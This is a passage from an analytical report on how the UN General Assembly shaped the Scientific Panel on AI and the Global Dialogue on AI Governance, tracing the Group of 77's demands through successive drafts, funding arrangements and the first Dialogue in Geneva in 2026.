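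These verbs have fairly settled meanings at the UN. The Assembly uses "decides" to settle a matter within its own powers and "requests" to instruct the Secretary-General. "Stresses" only records a view, and "encourages" leaves the choice to the recipient. An agency could ignore paragraph 9 without breaking any rule, and one that chose to act would not have to go beyond its existing "mandates and resources".

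The Group may have lost less here than the change of verbs suggests. Specialised agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union have their own governing bodies and budgets, so the Assembly could not simply have ordered them to act. Rev 3 also seemed to involve 40 volunteer scientists in delivering assistance, though they had no staff or money for it. The final version leaves that work to the agencies and lists what they might do, including research, progress reports and "tailored assistance". The fellowships were a more tangible loss, because they would have trained particular people. They do not appear in Rev 2, Rev 3 or the final text.

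### Staff and donors

Fellowships would have cost money, and the resolution provides none. Paragraph 10 requests the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", which means without a new budget. Two weeks after the adoption, Mishra and Manger (2025) pointed out in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* that the UN was cutting its workforce and that its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had only a handful of secure posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding.

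Governments did not want to give the digital office sole charge of the secretariat. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes UN bodies competing for shrinking donations and lobbying governments to strengthen their own mandates. The resolution therefore calls on the whole UN system, including a working group of the agencies that deal with AI, but the digital office still coordinates the secretariat.

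The preliminary report names 21 people in the secretariat. Nine belong to the digital office, including its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, and two who handle fundraising and logistics. Another nine, from bodies such as UNESCO and the UN human rights office, served as rapporteurs. The remaining three, from the United Nations University, helped with editing and drafting and answered to the Panel on content, which was meant to protect its independence. The Group did not get a dedicated office, but the Panel has more help than the words "existing resources" might suggest, including many staff borrowed from other UN bodies.

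For everything else, paragraph 11 encourages governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to make voluntary contributions. Rev 2 did not require naming donors. Rev 3 added that contributions must be public "in the interest of full transparency", which closely matches what the Group had requested in March.

The preliminary report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation, as donors. According to the secretariat, the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. The list does not give amounts or separate money from help in kind, so readers cannot tell whether one donor paid for nearly everything. The Panel's total cost does not appear to be public either. The disclosure is far from complete, but none of the acknowledged donors is an AI company.

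Voluntary funding can weaken independence even if donors never see a draft, because they decide each time whether to pay again. In June Bengio called further meetings like the one in Madrid "vital" and asked governments to keep funding them. Scientists who depend on this funding have some reason to avoid offending the countries that provide it. There is no evidence that any donor has exploited this. But a week after the Panel's preliminary report came out, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that the report left open how the Panel secures and demonstrates its independence.

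Paying for the Panel from the UN's regular budget would have spread the cost across all member states. That funding would also have been at some risk, because the United States, the largest contributor to that budget, opposes the Panel.

Equal participation depends on the same donors. Paragraph 11 mentions travel support for representatives and stakeholders from developing countries, but only as something donors might offer. Poorer countries may have to wait for an offer before sending officials and researchers to Geneva or New York, while rich countries can send theirs at any time. Donors may also have their own preferences about whom to bring.

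### Paying for capacity-building

The Secretary-General addressed the much larger cost of capacity-building in a separate 2025 report on "innovative voluntary financing options". Mishra and Manger mention three possible mechanisms: a Global Fund on AI, a platform to coordinate existing regional funds, and a system to coordinate in-kind contributions. They warn that technology companies could use such funding to gain political influence or privileged access to new markets and talent.

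In January 2026 the Group of 77 welcomed the Secretary-General's report and insisted that discussions of AI governance come with "adequate financing, capacity-building, and technology transfer", in particular from developed to developing countries. Voluntary financing may never be adequate, because no donor has to make up a shortfall. In June the Group asked the Panel how such financing could become predictable and accessible. In July the Panel wrote that the Global Fund, which was still a proposal, "may help".

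## What the Global Dialogue can decide

In March 2025 the Group of 77 wanted the Dialogue to produce "policy recommendations, shared governance frameworks, international cooperation mechanisms" or similar results. Governments would work towards these in their own track, which would cover regulation, voluntary commitments and standards. Companies, academics and civil society would discuss technical and ethical questions in a second track.

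The first Dialogue, in July 2026, led to a summary by its two co-chairs. Governments are due to make their first attempt at an agreement in 2027.

### What the Group wanted

In the United Nations elements paper of February, the co-facilitators suggested "connected" tracks for governments and stakeholders. The Group rejected that word. It argued that governments should lead on policy while others contribute their expertise, and it left any links between the tracks for later discussion. This division has some basis, since governments would have to turn a shared framework into law.

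The Group also opposed moving the Dialogue to a different place each year, because this could "hamper the ability of developing countries" to take part. It did not explain how, but cost is the likely reason. A small country may have one diplomat in New York who covers technology and several other subjects. If the meeting moves, the country has to pay for travel or send somebody who has not followed the earlier discussions, while richer countries can send the same specialists anywhere.

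The elements paper also raised the possibility of "combining existing meetings and fora" on AI. The Group strongly rejected this, fearing that the Dialogue would become a mere "coordination mechanism" for other UN work. The Group also saw no need for a high-level review of either body, but gave no reason.

### The case against a forum for states

The civil society letter of April 2025, published by ARTICLE 19, opposed any results negotiated only among governments. The signatories argued that governments already dealt with AI in the General Assembly and the Security Council, so further negotiations would duplicate that work. They wanted the Dialogue to connect people affected by AI directly with those developing it, and its discussions to feed into the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy that is open to all stakeholders. The Group's two tracks would have kept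 governments largely out of such conversations.

Business groups also opposed separate tracks. The ICC pointed out that governments had agreed in the Global Digital Compact to a Dialogue involving "governments and all relevant stakeholders". The ICC supported non-binding results because participants could then share experience instead of arguing over wording.

Duplication is a reasonable concern, but less so for countries outside the main AI forums. Most of the Group's members do not belong to the G7 or the OECD, where richer countries have developed their own AI principles. If countries only exchange views in the Dialogue, G7 and OECD members will probably continue to set the terms of AI governance.

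The argument for holding the Dialogue alongside existing meetings is mostly practical. The UN had no new budget for it, and delegates who are already in a city do not need a second trip. Small delegations might therefore find the Dialogue easier to attend this way than as a separate meeting, even one with a fixed location.

### From a declaration to "common understandings"

Under the zero draft, the Dialogue would have produced only a co-chairs' summary. Each later draft added another result, but the co-facilitators kept changing what that result would be.

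| Text (2025) | Result besides the summary | Who would lead the work | Adoption by the Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | None | No one | None |
| Rev 1 | Declaration on AI governance | Co-chairs of a Dialogue in New York | Yes |
| Rev 2 | Chapter on AI in the high-level review | Not specified | Presumably with the rest of the review |
| Rev 3 | Separate resolution on AI governance | Two new co-facilitators | Yes, before the review |
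| Rev 4 | Declaration reflecting "common understandings" | Co-facilitators of the review | Not specified |
| Final text | "Common understandings" on priority areas | Co-chairs of the second Dialogue | Not specified |

Assembly resolutions on a subject like AI are not legally binding on states, and the Assembly normally adopts declarations by resolution. Rev 1 and Rev 3 therefore offered results of roughly equal legal weight. The value of either result would have been political, because once governments have agreed on wording, diplomats can quote it in later talks, and a government that wants to abandon it has to explain why.

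Rev 1 probably came closest to what the Group wanted. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, that draft would have had the co-chairs consult governments on a declaration whenever the Dialogue met in New York. If New York had hosted every second year, governments would have negotiated a text every two years, which is what Iran later said the Group had asked for. From Rev 2 onwards, the drafts provided for only one such text, linked to the 2027 review of the Compact.

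The chapter in Rev 2 of the UN General Assembly text would have been part of a review of digital policy as a whole, so governments could have traded its wording for concessions on other subjects. Rev 3 avoided this by giving AI its own resolution.

Rev 4 of the UN General Assembly text restored the declaration, but only as "an input" to the review, and did not commit the Assembly to adopting it. It also invited stakeholders to endorse the declaration, which is hard to reconcile with the Group's view that governments should lead on policy. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* identifies the paragraph on the declaration as the main substantive change from Rev 3.

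In the final text, the UN General Assembly replaced negotiations on a declaration with "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings". In negotiations, governments usually settle a text line by line. Consultations can be looser, and "common understandings" have no standard form at the UN, so they could be a detailed document or a one-page list of topics. The resolution also has no provision for governments failing to agree.

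In the final version, the co-chairs can write a summary on their own authority, but common understandings need the agreement of governments. Stakeholders may contribute to the consultations on these understandings, but only governments decide. The Group therefore got a separate stage for governments, though with a much weaker result than it wanted.

### The format of the meeting

The Dialogue lasts at most two days. Governments and stakeholders meet in one plenary, which includes a "high-level governmental segment" instead of a separate track for governments. Thematic discussions and the Panel's presentation of its report take up the remaining time. When this format appeared in Rev 2, the civil society group Global Partners Digital also complained that it reduced stakeholder engagement to a single plenary segment.

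The meeting's two days are too short for serious negotiation. If each of the UN's 193 members spoke for only three minutes, the speeches would take almost ten hours. That negotiation has to happen in the months before or after.

The Group got part of what it wanted on location. Under the zero draft, the Assembly would have invited any member state to host future Dialogues. Since Rev 3, the text has had them alternate between Geneva and New York. Many countries have diplomatic missions in both cities, which reduces travel costs. But the missions have different staff, so a small country may still lose the continuity that the Group wanted. The signatories of the civil society letter preferred Geneva, citing the "geopolitical context" and the risks that activists from developing countries would face in New York.

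The Group also kept the Dialogue from being merged with existing meetings, but the resolution requires it to be held alongside them. In 2026 it is paired with AI for Good, a summit run by the International Telecommunication Union, and in 2027 with a UN forum on science, technology and innovation.

### The continuation clause

In the zero draft, Rev 1 and Rev 2, both bodies "shall be reviewed" during the high-level review of the Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session. From Rev 3 onwards, the Assembly "may" use that review to decide whether to continue the two bodies' terms of reference.

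The word "may" makes this optional. The Assembly could renew the terms, rewrite them, close one or both bodies, or do nothing. If it does nothing, both bodies will probably continue, because the resolution has no end date and provides for a Dialogue every year. But a government that wanted to close them could argue that their terms need a decision to continue. The resolution does not mention renewing the Panel members' three-year terms or choosing their successors.

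The Assembly can change its own resolutions at any time, so the clause gives it no new power and mainly gives opponents an obvious occasion to raise the question. That may be why the Group disliked the idea of a review. Developing countries with few specialists need time to build expertise and contacts in a new forum, and donors may hesitate to fund bodies with an uncertain future.

The change from "shall" to "may" came after the Group had refused to support Rev 2, and it made the review less certain. But the new wording also introduced the question of whether the terms should continue at all, whereas participants in a routine review might have assumed that they would.

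If the Group is prepared to give up consensus, it could also use its majority in the review to reopen demands it did not win in 2025, such as regular negotiated outcomes.

### From the launch to Geneva

The Assembly's President launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, as Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* reports. At the meeting, the Group of 77 called for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes". It welcomed the Dialogue as a platform for governments, academia, companies and civil society, and did not repeat its demand for separate tracks.

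Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia became co-chairs of the first Dialogue. At their first consultation, on 13 January 2026, the Group of 77 again asked for a "strong intergovernmental foundation". It wanted an intergovernmental focus to guide the meeting's format, location and participation, although the resolution had already settled much of this.

Others wanted the co-chairs to seek more than the resolution required. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, a policy institute at New York University, proposed six results from the first two Dialogues. They included a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI systems, another for capacity-building and access to AI, and a declaration on information integrity. It also warned against spending the first meeting on "two days of scripted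 national statements".

The co-chairs gave stakeholders a larger role than the Group had originally proposed, inviting them to help lead the thematic discussions alongside governments. The invitation drew 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations, according to a letter of 8 June from the United Nations (2026).

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees from 163 national delegations, which included over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 other organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. It is unclear why the figures differ. Both show broad attendance, though the count of 163 delegations suggests that about 30 UN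 members sent none.

The programme reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments and stakeholders separate segments on the first day. Governments had two hours in plenary, and stakeholders then had one hour on the same theme. In the afternoon, a session on AI's social and economic implications ran at the same time as one on bridging AI divides. Both subjects were important to the Group, but a country with a single delegate had to miss one of the sessions. Governments and stakeholders came together again for a moderated exchange in the closing plenary, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

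Uruguay spoke for the Group. In that statement, the Group of 77 still wanted member states "at the centre" of the process and expected them to provide its "political direction". But it concentrated on implementation, and set out four areas for practical results:

- making capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation
- putting voluntary financing for it into operation
- using the Dialogue to connect policy discussions with partnerships and technical help
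- improving coordination across the UN

The Group wanted to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained "access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships". This is a demanding test for a two-day meeting with no money to distribute. The Dialogue can introduce governments to possible donors and partners, but cannot require anyone to help. The Group did not ask for a separate government track or mention the common understandings due in 2027. It may have turned to practical assistance because the resolution left it little to gain on the Dialogue's format before the 2027 review.

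### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" they identified. The first is that AI can support development if countries build capacity as well as gain access. The second is that gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills persist, and closing them requires sustained investment. The other two concern human rights, especially the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation.

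The first two areas are close to the Group's position, but the wording leaves open who should pay for the investment. It also records the co-chairs' observations, so governments have not committed to any of it. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Those differences include much of what governments argued about in 2025.

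Civil society groups had hoped for firmer conclusions on human rights. They asked the co-chairs to include prohibitions on uses of AI such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of the four areas of convergence includes a prohibition.

### Preparing for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's President appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as its co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They have to write a summary and, unlike their predecessors, also seek agreement among governments.

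Williams and Cha do not have much time. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) puts the high-level review in September 2027, four months after the meeting. The first co-chairs took two months to publish their summary. If Williams and Cha take as long, they will have only about two months left before the review. They can start the consultations before May, since the resolution sets no start date for them.

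It is harder to find common understandings that are more than platitudes. Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that including every country gives the UN legitimacy but makes agreement on substance more difficult. The United States may refuse to join any common understandings, since it objected in 2025 even to seeking them. Other governments could go ahead without it, as they did when they appointed the Panel, but the understandings would then carry less weight.
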